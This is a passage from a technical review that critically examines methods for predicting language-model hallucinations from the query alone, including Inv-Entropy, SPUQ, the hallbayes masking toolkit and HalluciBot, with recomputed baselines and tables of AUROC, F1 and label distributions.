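4. Calculate −Σ_i d_i ln d_i.

The procedure repeats these steps with 30 random selections of answers and averages the results. The name refers to the direction of the calculation, from answers back to the wordings that could have produced them.

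Suppose a query has ten wordings, and every pair of different wordings has a similarity of 0.8. If all ten answers are identical, each d_i is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the ten answers have nothing in common, each d_i is 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or 0.12, and the score rises to 2.57. Identical answers score 2.30 rather than the zero that ordinary entropy would give, because the walk is then equally likely to end at any of the ten wordings. The range is narrow, but ranking queries only requires their scores to be in the right order.

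The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo on trivia, science, web-search, academic, and school mathematics questions. The table gives AUROC. "Best older method" means the strongest of seven existing methods on each dataset. The ten-answer version of Inv-Entropy uses one answer per wording.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |
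| Best older method | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Inv-Entropy, 10 answers | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.659 | 0.604 | 0.677 |
| Inv-Entropy, 50 answers | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |

The full method ranked first on all five datasets, but its lead was much larger than the standard deviations (around 0.05) only on MMLU. The ten-answer version beat the best older method only on TriviaQA. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from answering each wording several times, which takes a lot of computation, and these results do not establish that rewording does better than older methods with equal computation.

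A second method, which perturbed the questions with a genetic algorithm, gave higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases. This is surprising because the algorithm can damage a question. It replaced important words with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deleted some, and spliced the variants together. In a question asking which golfer won both the British and US Opens in 1982, for example, it replaced "golfer" with "driver" or "medalist".

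Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, found something similar with questions about images. They had a small model generate new questions from the image and the original answer, then counted how often the main model repeated that answer. Greater consistency went with greater accuracy on all three datasets, even though many of the new questions were not true rephrasings. The link was weakest on questions designed to fool models. A model that has learned who the 1982 champion was can probably still name him when the question is garbled. Changes in a question's meaning make the error rate unreliable, because it compares every answer with one reference. A disagreement score can still be useful if those changes alter well-learned answers less often than others.

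### Does rewording beat resampling at equal cost?

Wang and Zhang's benchmark comes closest to a fair test, and it uses more recent models (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini). Each model answered the original question five times for the resampling methods, and answered the original and four rewordings for SPUQ and Inv-Entropy. All the methods then scored the same separately generated, low-temperature answer, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison.

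The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models and multiplied by 100. HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts, and CoQA consists of conversations about a supplied passage. SelfCheckGPT measures how much the resampled answers contradict the delivered one. "Embedding similarity" is the average similarity between pairs of resampled answers.

| Method | Questions asked | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
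|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SelfCheckGPT | Original × 5 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Embedding similarity | Original × 5 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Semantic entropy | Original × 5 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| SPUQ | Original + 4 rewordings | 80.3 | 79.6 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Inv-Entropy | Original + 4 rewordings | 79.9 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |

Rewording had no general advantage. SPUQ did slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT, and Inv-Entropy did worst of the five methods. Rewording also required more model calls, since generating the rewordings takes at least one. Each combination of model and dataset was tested on 500 questions, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

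The pattern across datasets is more informative. SPUQ and the embedding method are the most closely matched pair because they use the same similarity measure, although they combine the similarities differently. SPUQ was 3.8 points better on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and 2.9 points worse on CoQA, where the answer depends on a passage. Many questions in a conversation, such as "And where did he go next?", make sense only in context, so rewording can easily change their meaning. The HalluciBot data support a similar suspicion, since rewording disrupted answers most in the extractive format. Rewording may therefore be worth the extra computation for self-contained factual questions but harmful for questions that depend on context.

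Alternatives that use less compute did about as well. When a model listed several candidate answers in a single reply and divided 100% between them, its stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 77.1, almost the same as SPUQ's. Repeating that request five times and combining the results raised the average to 82.5. SteerConf, which perturbs the instructions instead of the question, had the highest average, 82.6. It prompts the model for an answer and a confidence level under instructions to use different degrees of caution, then multiplies the average confidence, the consistency of the confidence across prompts, and the share of prompts that produced the most common answer.

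When a service exposes token probabilities, repeated answers may be unnecessary. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On TriviaQA, the average similarity of five answers gave an AUROC of 0.793, while the probability the model assigned to a single answer gave 0.841. That probability takes almost no extra computation, but it can only be used as a check after the model has answered.

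### Masking the details of a query

Chlon and colleagues (2025) put the approach in *Predictable Compression Failures* into practice with a software toolkit, hallbayes, which removes information from a query rather than rewording it. It makes several copies of the query with the names, numbers and other specifics masked, and has the model decide repeatedly, for the full query and for each copy, whether to answer or refuse. An unchanged decision suggests that the details hardly mattered.

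The decision rule compares two quantities. The first, Δ, is the information that the details supply, measured as the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's decision on the full query and on the masked copies. The other is the minimum information needed to raise the probability of an event from q, its rate under masking, to a target p:

Δ ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

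Suppose the target is 95% and the model chooses to answer each masked copy 20% of the time. The right-hand side is then 1.34 nats. If the model always chooses to answer the full query, Δ is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, and the rule allows an answer. If it chooses to answer only 60% of the time, Δ is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and the rule requires a refusal.

The inequality is a standard result about information, but its use here rests on two assumptions. The first is that the masked copies fairly represent what the model would do without the relevant information. Masking different words changes both q and Δ, and so can change the decision. The second, more questionable assumption is that a model's decision to answer indicates that its answer would be correct. The inequality applies only to the event the software counts, which here is the model's decision to answer.

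In the earlier question about the state that Atchison County's namesake came from, a model with a firm but false belief about Atchison would answer the full question and refuse the masked one, just as a well-informed model would, so both would pass. Masking can expose a guess based on the general form of a question, but it cannot guarantee a 5% error rate unless someone has checked the model's decisions against correct answers.

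### The precision of six answers, and what they cost

If the answers are independent, the standard error of an error rate estimated from n of them is

√(p_h (1 − p_h) / n)

If two of six answers are wrong, the standard error of the estimated error rate is 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 70% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Six correct answers out of six are reassuring but far from conclusive, because a query with a true error rate of one in three will produce that result about 9% of the time. Halving the standard error requires four times as many answers.

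Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy because they miss rare answers. Suppose a model gives X two-thirds of the time and Y and Z one-sixth each, for a true entropy of 0.87 nats. The entropy calculated from six answers will average only 0.67 nats. It can also take only eleven values, because there are only eleven ways to divide six answers into groups by size. Many queries will therefore get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

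Fifty answers to ten wordings are less informative than fifty independent answers, because answers to the same wording tend to be similar. If the correlation within a wording is r and each wording has m answers, the variance of their average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five answers per wording and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 50 answers give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Adding a new wording therefore usually improves an estimate of the average error rate over possible wordings more than adding another answer to an existing wording.

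These are the numbers of model calls per query, not counting any separate call for the delivered answer.

| Procedure | Calls to reword | Trial answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resampling, six answers | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Labelling a query for HalluciBot | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| SPUQ with five paraphrases | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| "Just rephrase it!" with ten rewordings | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Inv-Entropy | 1 | 50 | 51 |

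The prompt in "Just rephrase it!" returns one rewording at a time, so that step needs ten calls. These totals are only a rough guide to price because the calls differ in length. A paraphrase of a short question costs much less than an answer with a long chain of reasoning. Gao and colleagues point out that the calls can run in parallel. The user then waits for roughly two rounds, one to write the paraphrases and one to answer them, but the operator still pays for every call.

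## How does HalluciBot predict risk from the query alone?

HalluciBot is a small classifier trained to predict labels obtained by perturbing a large collection of benchmark questions in advance, so it does not need to perturb each new query.

The 369,837 questions came from 13 public datasets. SQuAD, SciQ and TruthfulQA each appeared in two formats, making 16 question sets (one extractive, nine multiple-choice and six closed-book). Each question had six wordings, with one answer per wording, for a total of 2,219,022 answers. Watson and colleagues kept each dataset's original division into training, validation and test questions. They trained the classifier on the training questions, chose its settings on the validation questions and measured its final performance on the test questions.

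| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Queries | 302,492 | 44,491 | 22,854 |
| Extractive | 26.5% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 31.8% | 94.4% |
| Closed-book | 58.3% | 55.1% | 5.6% |
| Share with the label "hallucinatory" | 54.0% | 61.4% | 59.3% |

The test set differs greatly from the training data. Some of the largest datasets, including HotpotQA and TriviaQA, have no public answers for their test questions, so the researchers could not label those questions. The remaining test questions were almost all multiple choice, and none were extractive.

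Even the multiple-choice questions in the test are mostly of a kind that is rare in the training data. MMLU supplies 13,545 of the test questions, or 59%, but only 281 of the training questions, according to *HalluciBot*, a longer version of the paper (Watson and Cho, 2024). The test is therefore fairly demanding for multiple choice, but it provides very little evidence about the two formats that make up 85% of the training data.

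### What the label measures

A query is labeled "hallucinatory" if at least one of its six answers is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of getting this label is 11% when each answer has a 2% chance of error, 47% at 10%, and 74% at 20%. The label also depends on how many rewordings the researchers chose to make. With ten rewordings instead of five, a query with a 5% error rate would get the label 43% of the time instead of 26%.

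Many of the positive labels belong to questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly in their original wording. It was right on 68.6% of the original wordings, but it got all six versions, including the original, right for only 44.3% of queries. So for about 24% of all queries, it answered the original correctly but got at least one rewording wrong. These queries account for 44% of the positive labels in the whole collection. In the test set, they account for about half, calculated from Watson and Cho's results for each dataset. In some cases the rewording had probably changed the question.

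Watson and colleagues suggest that institutions could use HalluciBot to measure "user accountability", on the theory that poorly constructed queries lead to errors. But a positive label often means that the user's own wording worked and a machine-written alternative failed, so it would be unfair to hold the label against the user.

A score that predicts this label is also not the probability that the next answer will be wrong. If a query's answers fail independently at a rate e, the probability of a positive label is

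P = 1 − (1 − e)^6

and so a calibrated score P corresponds to an error rate of

e = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/6)

A score of 50% then means that a single answer has about an 11% chance of being wrong. The conversion is rough because the answers to one query are not independent. GPT-3.5 Turbo got all six wrong for 20% of queries, far more often than independent errors would produce. Still, the chance of at least one error in six answers can't be lower than the average chance of error in one.

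Training on the error rate itself would avoid much of this. A query with one wrong answer in six would have a target of 0.17 and a query with six wrong answers a target of 1, whereas HalluciBot's yes-or-no label is the same for both. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) takes this approach, treating the task as risk estimation. It uses repeated sampling to produce graded ("soft") targets, then trains a classifier to predict them from a model's internal representations.

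### What each part of the classifier added

HalluciBot is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that classifies text instead of writing it. RoBERTa converts a whole passage of up to about 500 tokens into a list of numbers, which a final layer uses to compute a probability for each class. The smaller version has about 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning it took five passes through the data and about 36 hours on a single Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor.

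The classifier receives only the question and a format tag, such as "[MULTIPLE CHOICE]", without the passage or options that GPT-3.5 Turbo had when it answered. Some questions are impossible to assess this way, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", because their difficulty depends entirely on the missing text.

Watson and colleagues added the other parts one at a time and measured the result. Precision and recall are for the label "hallucinatory", and all figures are percentages.

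| Version | Validation accuracy | Validation F1 | Test accuracy | Test precision | Test recall | Test F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Question text only | 64.1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 69.6 |
| + format tag | 73.0 | 76.8 | 69.0 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| + consensus output | 73.0 | 77.0 | 68.7 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| + Platt calibration | 73.6 | 78.8 | 69.5 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| + tuned threshold | 73.6 | 80.2 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 82.6 | 76.0 |

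The format tag made the largest difference to accuracy, adding 8.9 points on the validation set but only 2.9 on the test set. The gap is probably due to SQuAD, whose questions make up 26% of the validation data and appear there twice, once with their passage and once without. GPT-3.5 Turbo made at least one error on 25.5% of the questions with a passage and 89.8% of those without.

Without a tag, the classifier receives identical text for both versions of a SQuAD question and has to return identical scores. If it flagged every SQuAD question, it would be right 58% of the time. With the tag, it could flag only the closed-book versions and be right 82% of the time. That rule alone would raise overall validation accuracy by about six points. Most of what the tag contributed may therefore be the operator's existing knowledge that a question is easier when the prompt includes the answer.

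The consensus output is a second prediction from the same network. Its label is 1 if any of the six answers differ and 0 if they are all the same, and training minimises the errors on both labels together. This is meant to separate confusion, where the answers differ, from misconception, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A query that scores high for hallucination and low for disagreement would be a suspected misconception, which disagreement scores miss.

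The consensus output would be valuable if it worked, but no table in the AAAI paper gives its accuracy. Adding it barely changed the hallucination forecast. The researchers do use it when they rewrite queries.

Platt calibration turns the classifier's raw score z into the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

where the researchers fit the two constants a and b to the validation data. The raw probabilities probably needed correcting because training gave the rarer label extra weight, which pushes a classifier to behave as if the two labels were equally common. In the validation set, 61% of labels are positive.

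The calibration formula leaves the order of the scores unchanged as long as a is positive, so Watson and colleagues can't be quite right that it improves discrimination on borderline queries. Calibration changed the number of queries above 50%, which is why recall rose and precision fell.

The researchers tuned the threshold by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. They chose 0.341, which gave the highest F1 on the validation set. F1 doesn't count queries correctly left unflagged, so maximising it favours a low threshold. By the conversion above, 0.341 corresponds to an error rate of only about 7% per answer. On the test set, the lower threshold caught about 65 more hallucinatory queries per 1,000 and wrongly flagged about 70 more of the others.

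A larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, did no better. It reached 84.8% accuracy on the training data but 69.4% on the test set, so it seems to have fitted the training questions more closely without generalizing better.

### How much better is it than guessing?

HalluciBot's main results are a test accuracy of 69.5% and a test F1 of 76.0%. Watson and colleagues do not compare these results with a trivial baseline, as some other researchers do. For example, *KG-Guard* (2026), which detects hallucinations in answers drawn from databases of facts, includes one baseline that guesses at random and another that always predicts the more common label.

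A rule that flags every query in HalluciBot's test set is right 59.3% of the time and has an F1 of 74.4%. HalluciBot is about ten points better on test accuracy but less than two points better on test F1. Before the researchers tuned the threshold, HalluciBot's test F1 was lower than the rule's. On the validation set, the rule has an F1 of 76.1%, compared with 80.2% for HalluciBot.

A somewhat better baseline uses only the query's dataset and format. It flags a query if most training queries with the same dataset and format were labeled "hallucinatory". It would flag all of MMLU, OpenBookQA, MathQA and closed-book SciQ, and nothing else.

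| Rule | Test accuracy | Test F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag every query | 59.3% | 74.4% | 37% |
| Flag by dataset and format | 66.3% | 76.0% | 60% |
| HalluciBot, calibrated | 69.5% | 73.6% | 69% |
| HalluciBot, tuned threshold | 69.5% | 76.0% | 66% |

The two baselines and the whole macro F1 column are calculations from the tables in the two versions of the paper. Macro F1 averages the F1 for hallucinatory queries with the F1 for the others, so a rule that flags everything does badly. (The paper calls its 76.0% a macro F1, but its precision and recall show that it is the F1 for hallucinatory queries alone.)

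HalluciBot does no better than a forecaster that ignores the individual question on the measure the researchers optimised. It compares more favourably on accuracy and macro F1. The published results give three points on its receiver operating characteristic curve, which imply an estimated AUROC of at least 0.71 if the curve is concave. Ranking the test queries by dataset and format alone gives 0.67, so HalluciBot has evidently learned something about individual questions, but not much.

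The classifier could plausibly recognise a dataset from the text. MathQA consists of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made at least one error on 90% of its test questions. Many MMLU questions are unfinished sentences that the answer options complete. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls this kind of cue a question-side shortcut and tries to separate it from a model's genuine awareness of what it knows. HalluciBot classifies only the query text, so all its cues are on the question side. These cues can still be useful, for example by showing that arithmetic is risky for a certain model. But real users do not write like the 13 benchmarks, so cues that identify a benchmark may be missing from their queries.

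In concrete terms, about 593 of every 1,000 test queries have the label "hallucinatory". At the tuned threshold, HalluciBot catches about 490 of them and misses 103. It also flags about 207 of the 407 other queries, slightly more than half. (These counts are calculations from the published precision and recall. They imply an accuracy of 69.0%, half a point below the reported figure.)

With those numbers, HalluciBot flags about 70% of all test queries, so an operator who used it to decide when to search for sources would search for most questions. Watson and colleagues also report that it could avoid unnecessary rewrites for 46.6% of test queries, but the tuned threshold leaves only about 30% unflagged. The 46.6% presumably comes from a version with a higher threshold, which would also miss more of the hallucinatory queries.

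### Borderline queries and the number of wrong answers

HalluciBot has the most trouble with queries for which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one or two wrong answers out of six. Watson and colleagues report considerable confusion on these queries and much less on those with three or more wrong answers. Queries with one or two wrong answers make up 21% of the test set and about a third of its positive labels.

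Part of this confusion comes from the labels, not the classifier. If a query has a true error rate of one in six, a second run would produce six correct answers about 33% of the time, and the label would flip. No classifier could predict that random change. A fair evaluation would sample many more answers to each test query, or repeat the labelling to measure how often the two sets of labels agree. Without one of these checks, nobody can tell how far 69.5% is from the best achievable accuracy.

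Watson and Cho also trained versions that predict the number of wrong answers, from zero to six. One of them treats the seven numbers as unrelated classes. Another uses ordinal regression, which takes their order into account. It computes a single risk value f for the query and learns six cutpoints, c_1 to c_6, that divide the scale into seven zones. The probability that at most k answers are wrong is

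1 / (1 + exp(−(c_(k+1) − f)))

for k from 0 to 5. A query near a cutpoint is then likely to end up in a neighbouring zone if the prediction is wrong, instead of at the other end of the scale.

The table shows how often the true number was the most likely class ("top 1") or among the three most likely ("top 3"). The last row gives calculated results for a forecaster that ignores the query and always ranks zero first, six second and one third, following their frequency in the training data.

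| Version | Validation, top 1 | Validation, top 3 | Test, top 1 | Test, top 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa-large with tag | 47.6% | 73.0% | 38.8% | 63.8% |
| Same, with ordinal regression | 48.0% | 67.5% | 40.7% | 62.3% |
| Always 0, then 6, then 1 | 38.5% | 72.8% | 40.3% | 65.5% |

Only HalluciBot's top-1 results on the validation set are clearly better than the fixed ranking's. Its 73% top-3 accuracy, which Watson and Cho list among their main contributions, is 0.2 points above the fixed ranking's, and on the test set the fixed ranking scores higher.

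The fixed ranking does well because the extremes are common. GPT-3.5 Turbo got all six answers right for 33% of closed-book questions and all six wrong for 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to HalluciBot if the researchers gave rarer classes extra weight here too, since that lowers accuracy on the common ones. The average distance between the predicted and true numbers would be more informative, because top-1 accuracy counts a prediction of five when the truth is six as a full error, even though it is off by only one.

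### Six wordings, six forecasts

Watson and Cho publish HalluciBot's predictions for ten questions and their rewordings. One question has a predicted risk of 12.3% when worded as "Is military conscription mandatory in the United States?" and 73.7% when worded as "Do US citizens have to serve in the military?" Predictions for its four other wordings range from 12.5% to 39.7%.

The predicted risk varies even more for the question about Atchison County's namesake. It is 6.1% for "Which state did the namesake of Atchison County belong to?" and 84.6% for a version that asks for the "home state of the individual". If the published values are on the calibrated scale, at least six of the ten examples have wordings on both sides of the tuned threshold of 34.1%.

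In Watson and Cho's interpretation, the differences are real because some wordings make GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to hallucinate, and HalluciBot detects which ones. This is possible, since the model's answers do vary with wording. The scale also exaggerates the contrast, because 12.3% and 73.7% correspond to error rates of about 2% and 20% per answer if the errors are independent. "Conscription" is also more precise than "have to serve", which could include jury-style obligations or registration for a draft.

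The other reading is that the classifier is unstable, and its training makes this more likely. The researchers gave each original query one label, which describes the results for all six wordings together. If one of the rewordings had been the original, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have produced a similar set of alternatives and, most of the time, the same label. A classifier that predicted this label well should therefore give nearly the same score to every wording of a question. HalluciBot had no training examples in which one wording of a question was safe and another risky, so the large differences are more likely to come from superficial features, such as whether a phrase resembles the questions in a difficult dataset.

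The researchers already had the data to test whether HalluciBot's scores contain real information about wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 1.85 million rewordings, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong. They could score every rewording with HalluciBot and check whether, among the six versions of the same question, the ones with higher predicted risk failed more often. Neither version of the paper reports this comparison, and ten examples without the corresponding answers can't replace it. Until someone makes it, an operator who wants a stable forecast would do better to average the scores of several wordings, though that requires a language model to write them.

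### New questions and new models

HalluciBot is useful only if its performance carries over to questions unlike those in its training data and to language models other than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The paper's own evidence on new questions is mixed. HalluciBot's accuracy falls from 80.4% on the training data to 73.6% on validation and 69.5% on the test set, where most questions come from MMLU, which is barely represented in the training data. The drop is modest, but HalluciBot was only modestly better than guessing on the training data, and the sets also differ in difficulty and format. The papers do not report accuracy for each dataset, which would show whether HalluciBot can rank questions within MMLU or only distinguishes MMLU from easier collections.

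Related classifiers have had uneven success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of three small models to predict whether an answer would be correct. It used three question sets, testing each probe on its original set and, without retraining, on the others. The baseline was always guessing the more common label. Llama's probes beat the baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on their original sets and 15.2 points on the others. Gemma's beat it by the most on their original sets but did worse than the baseline, on average, on the others. Qwen's barely beat it even on their original sets.

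*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) examines the same problem in Gemma 3 4B, with medical and reading-comprehension questions, and concludes that its results "qualify several optimistic expectations". To illustrate the practical risk, it describes a clinical assistant whose error classifier is trained on one set of question logs and then has to work on a new hospital's portal. There is little reason to expect HalluciBot to transfer better, since it uses only the question's text, while these probes can use the model's internal state.

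Transfer to new models is the more serious problem, because every label records what GPT-3.5 Turbo did in one set of runs in the second half of 2023 or soon after. Watson and colleagues write that HalluciBot can generalise to closed systems available only through an API. This is true of the training procedure, which needs only a model's text output, but the existing classifier's scores may not be valid for another model. Watson and Cho acknowledge that HalluciBot learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone and propose training it on a mixture of models.

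Some of what HalluciBot learned probably still holds, since a question about an obscure county is harder than one about a capital city for almost any model that answers from memory. Other lessons are out of date, because its training data mark nearly all math word problems as risky and current models solve most of them easily.

Even if the ranking survived, the flags would become much less useful as models improved. Suppose a newer model produced at least one error on only 10% of queries, and HalluciBot still caught 82.6% of those and wrongly flagged 51% of the other queries. Only about 15% of its flags would be correct, compared with 70% on the original test set. An operator could raise the threshold, but would first need fresh labels from the new model to choose it.

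A shared task on hallucination detection gives some indirect evidence about what happens when the language model changes. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) fine-tuned four classifiers from the BERT family, which includes RoBERTa. The best reached an AUROC of 0.764 on the first subtask's test set. The baselines did worse there than in development, which the paper links to the difficulty of generalising to language models not seen in training. Those detectors assess finished answers, so at least their input changes with the model, whereas HalluciBot's input is only the query and stays the same.

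No independent team appears to have published a replication of HalluciBot or a version retrained on a newer model. In the developers' follow-up, Watson and colleagues again use 369,837 queries and relate hallucination to 22 linguistic features of the question. Retraining in full would require another 2.2 million answers, but a useful check would need far fewer. Someone could have a current model answer six wordings of each of two or three thousand test questions, then measure whether HalluciBot's old scores still rank the questions by hallucination risk better than the name of the dataset does.

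## Which wordings raise the risk, and does rewriting lower it?

HalluciBot scores a query's risk without explaining the score, so users don't know how to improve a query that scores badly. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson and colleagues looked for explanations in the language of the 369,837 queries from the HalluciBot project. They had GPT-4o check each query for 17 features, such as negation, rare words and pronouns with no clear referent, using a short definition and five examples per feature. By their account, GPT-4o also answered six filtered paraphrases of each query. They called a query safe if none of the six answers was wrong, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were.

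### Vague, tangled and unanswerable questions

The analysis uses ordinal regression, as one version of HalluciBot did, with two cutpoints between the three labels. A query's risk value η is the sum of the weights β of the features it has, and for either cutpoint τ,

ln [P(label above τ) / P(label below τ)] = η − τ

A feature with weight β multiplies the odds of a riskier label by e^β, its odds ratio. Lack of specificity has a weight of 0.868, which gives an odds ratio of 2.38. If a query has a 30% chance of being risky, lack of specificity raises that chance to just over 50%, complex clauses raise it to 43%, and answerability lowers it to 12%.

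| Feature | Example or meaning | Odds ratio | Adjusted change in the chance of "risky" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lack of specificity | "Tell me about Tesla." | 2.38 | +19.9 to +21.2 |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8.3 to +10.3 |
| Negation | "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?" | 1.36 | Not reported |
| Unclear pronouns | "It" or "he" with no referent | 1.24 | +5.9 to +7.1 |
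| Ambiguous words | "Java", the island or the language | 1.10 | +1.4 to +1.6 |
| Rare words | "Syzygy" | 1.10 | +0.9 to +1.5 |
| Specialist subject | Legal or medical terms | 1.00 | +0.1 to +0.6 |
| Superlatives | "Fastest", "smallest" | 0.90 | −3.2 to −2.5 |
| Clear intention | "Summarize the article in three bullets." | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Answerability | The answer is verifiable | 0.33 | Not reported |

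Rare words and specialist subjects, which often confuse people, hardly matter here.

The odds ratios come from a version of the regression that ignores the dataset and the question format, which can be badly misleading. For example, risk rises with query length among closed-book questions but falls with length in this regression. The length measure includes any passage supplied with the question, and questions with a passage are easier, so a longer query is partly a sign that the answer is in the prompt.

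The last column gives estimates meant to correct for such differences. For each feature, Watson and colleagues estimated how likely a query was to have it, given the query's other features, dataset and format. They then used two standard methods to compare queries with and without the feature that were about equally likely to have it. Complex clauses and lack of specificity still had clear effects, so they are the best candidates for causes.

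The link between answerability and hallucination risk is only an association. About 93% of the queries are tagged answerable, and the rest are so different that Watson and colleagues did not calculate an adjusted effect. A user also could not make an unanswerable question answerable without asking something else. GPT-4o assigned the tag, so it may partly reflect whether GPT-4o knew the answer. One published example of an unanswerable question is about the year in which Beyoncé would take a break from music, although she announced a hiatus in January 2010.

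Even for the two best candidates, much of the effect may come from what the questions are about. The tags describe the original query, but the model answers paraphrases of it. If a paraphrase simplified the nested clauses, the original clauses can't have caused the error, because the model never had to answer that version. Paraphrasing is less likely to supply missing information or make the subject easier. A question with nested clauses often asks for a chain of facts, and the model would still need the same facts if the question were split into short sentences. None of the 17 features measures how obscure the required fact is.

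A vague question with two reasonable readings usually has only one reference answer, so a true answer to the other reading counts as an error. In that case, making the question more specific would improve the score without preventing a false statement.

### Two problems with the labels

*What Makes a Good Query?* counts an answer as a hallucination if its weighted score exceeds 0.5. But according to the appendix, one part of the score is a language model's judgment of whether the answer is correct, and the other two measure similarity to the reference answer, so a perfect answer scores 1. Taken literally, the rule labels correct answers as hallucinations, which would reverse every finding in the table.

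The mistake is probably in the description, not the results. Closed-book questions have the most "risky" labels and extractive questions the fewest, as expected if "risky" means often wrong. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025) uses a score with the same three parts and weights, and there a low score indicates a hallucination.

The second problem is more serious. The table compares the distribution of labels with that of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers in the original HalluciBot experiment, both as percentages of queries.

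| Format | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 0 wrong | 1–3 wrong | 4–6 wrong | 2026 study: safe | Borderline | Risky |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extractive | 69.0 | 23.0 | 8.0 | 69.0 | 23.0 | 8.0 |
| Multiple choice | 47.4 | 29.8 | 22.8 | 47.0 | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Closed-book | 33.4 | 22.0 | 44.7 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 44.5 |

The two distributions are almost identical, even though the 2026 study describes a different model, different paraphrases and a different marking rule. GPT-4o is also much more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, with published scores of 81.4% and 53.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The simplest explanation is that the study reused the old labels, in which case its odds ratios describe GPT-3.5 Turbo. The match doesn't prove this, but the paper offers no other explanation.

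Watson and colleagues draw three rules from the results: add constraints such as a time or place, state the intended task, and make clear which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. They did not rewrite any queries to test these rules, and the third has little support, since ambiguous words changed the adjusted risk by less than two points.

### Rewriting until the score improves

In the HalluciBot paper, Watson and colleagues tested three ways to handle a flagged query. The first was to have GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite it once, and the second was to generate several rewrites and keep the one with the lowest HalluciBot score. The third was to switch to retrieval, in which software finds a relevant passage and gives it to the model with the question.

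The headline results are "class transitions", the share of flagged queries that HalluciBot no longer flags afterwards. This share was 30.2% for a single rewrite, 50.6% for the best of several and 60.0% for the switch to retrieval. These numbers measure changes in HalluciBot's predictions, not in the answers, so they would indicate fewer hallucinations only if HalluciBot could distinguish safer from riskier wordings of the same question, which the paper does not establish. Choosing the lowest of several scores also raises the pass rate even if the scores differ only by noise. And since HalluciBot doesn't compare a rewrite with the original, a rewrite can pass because it is an easier question.

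The paper also reports some results on real answers. "Informed" means the rewriting model received HalluciBot's verdict, and "consensus" means it also received the prediction of whether the answers would agree.

| Treatment of flagged queries | No longer flagged (%) | Multiple choice: at least one answer right (%) | Closed-book: similarity to reference (× 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uninformed rewrite | 14.8 | 92.9 | 41.7 |
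| Informed rewrite | 30.2 | 94.3 | 46.9 |
| Best of several | 50.6 | 95.2 | 47.4 |
| Informed rewrite, with consensus | 31.9 | 90.2 | 57.5 |
| Best of several, with consensus | 51.4 | 95.7 | 55.9 |

Watson and colleagues present the 95.7% as output accuracy, but it counts a question as correct if any of several answers is right, so a user who receives a single answer will see much lower accuracy. The paper labels this measure "Top-5", which suggests five answers per question. Five independent random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 76% of the time. In the original HalluciBot data, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly at the first attempt, but at least one of its six answers was correct for 91.6%.

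Uninformed rewriting of the same flagged queries scored 92.9%, so HalluciBot's guidance added at most 2.8 points. One of the informed versions did worse than the uninformed one. The paper gives no result for leaving the flagged queries alone, so whether rewriting itself helps is unknown.

The prompts make even the comparison between informed and uninformed rewriting hard to interpret. Under the uninformed prompt, the model rewrites a query only if it judges that a novice might find it ambiguous. Under the informed prompt, it receives the label "hallucinate", supposedly from a group of expert critics, and an explanation that ambiguity causes this label. More queries may have passed under the informed prompt simply because the model rewrote more of them. The model also receives this explanation when the real problem is an obscure fact.

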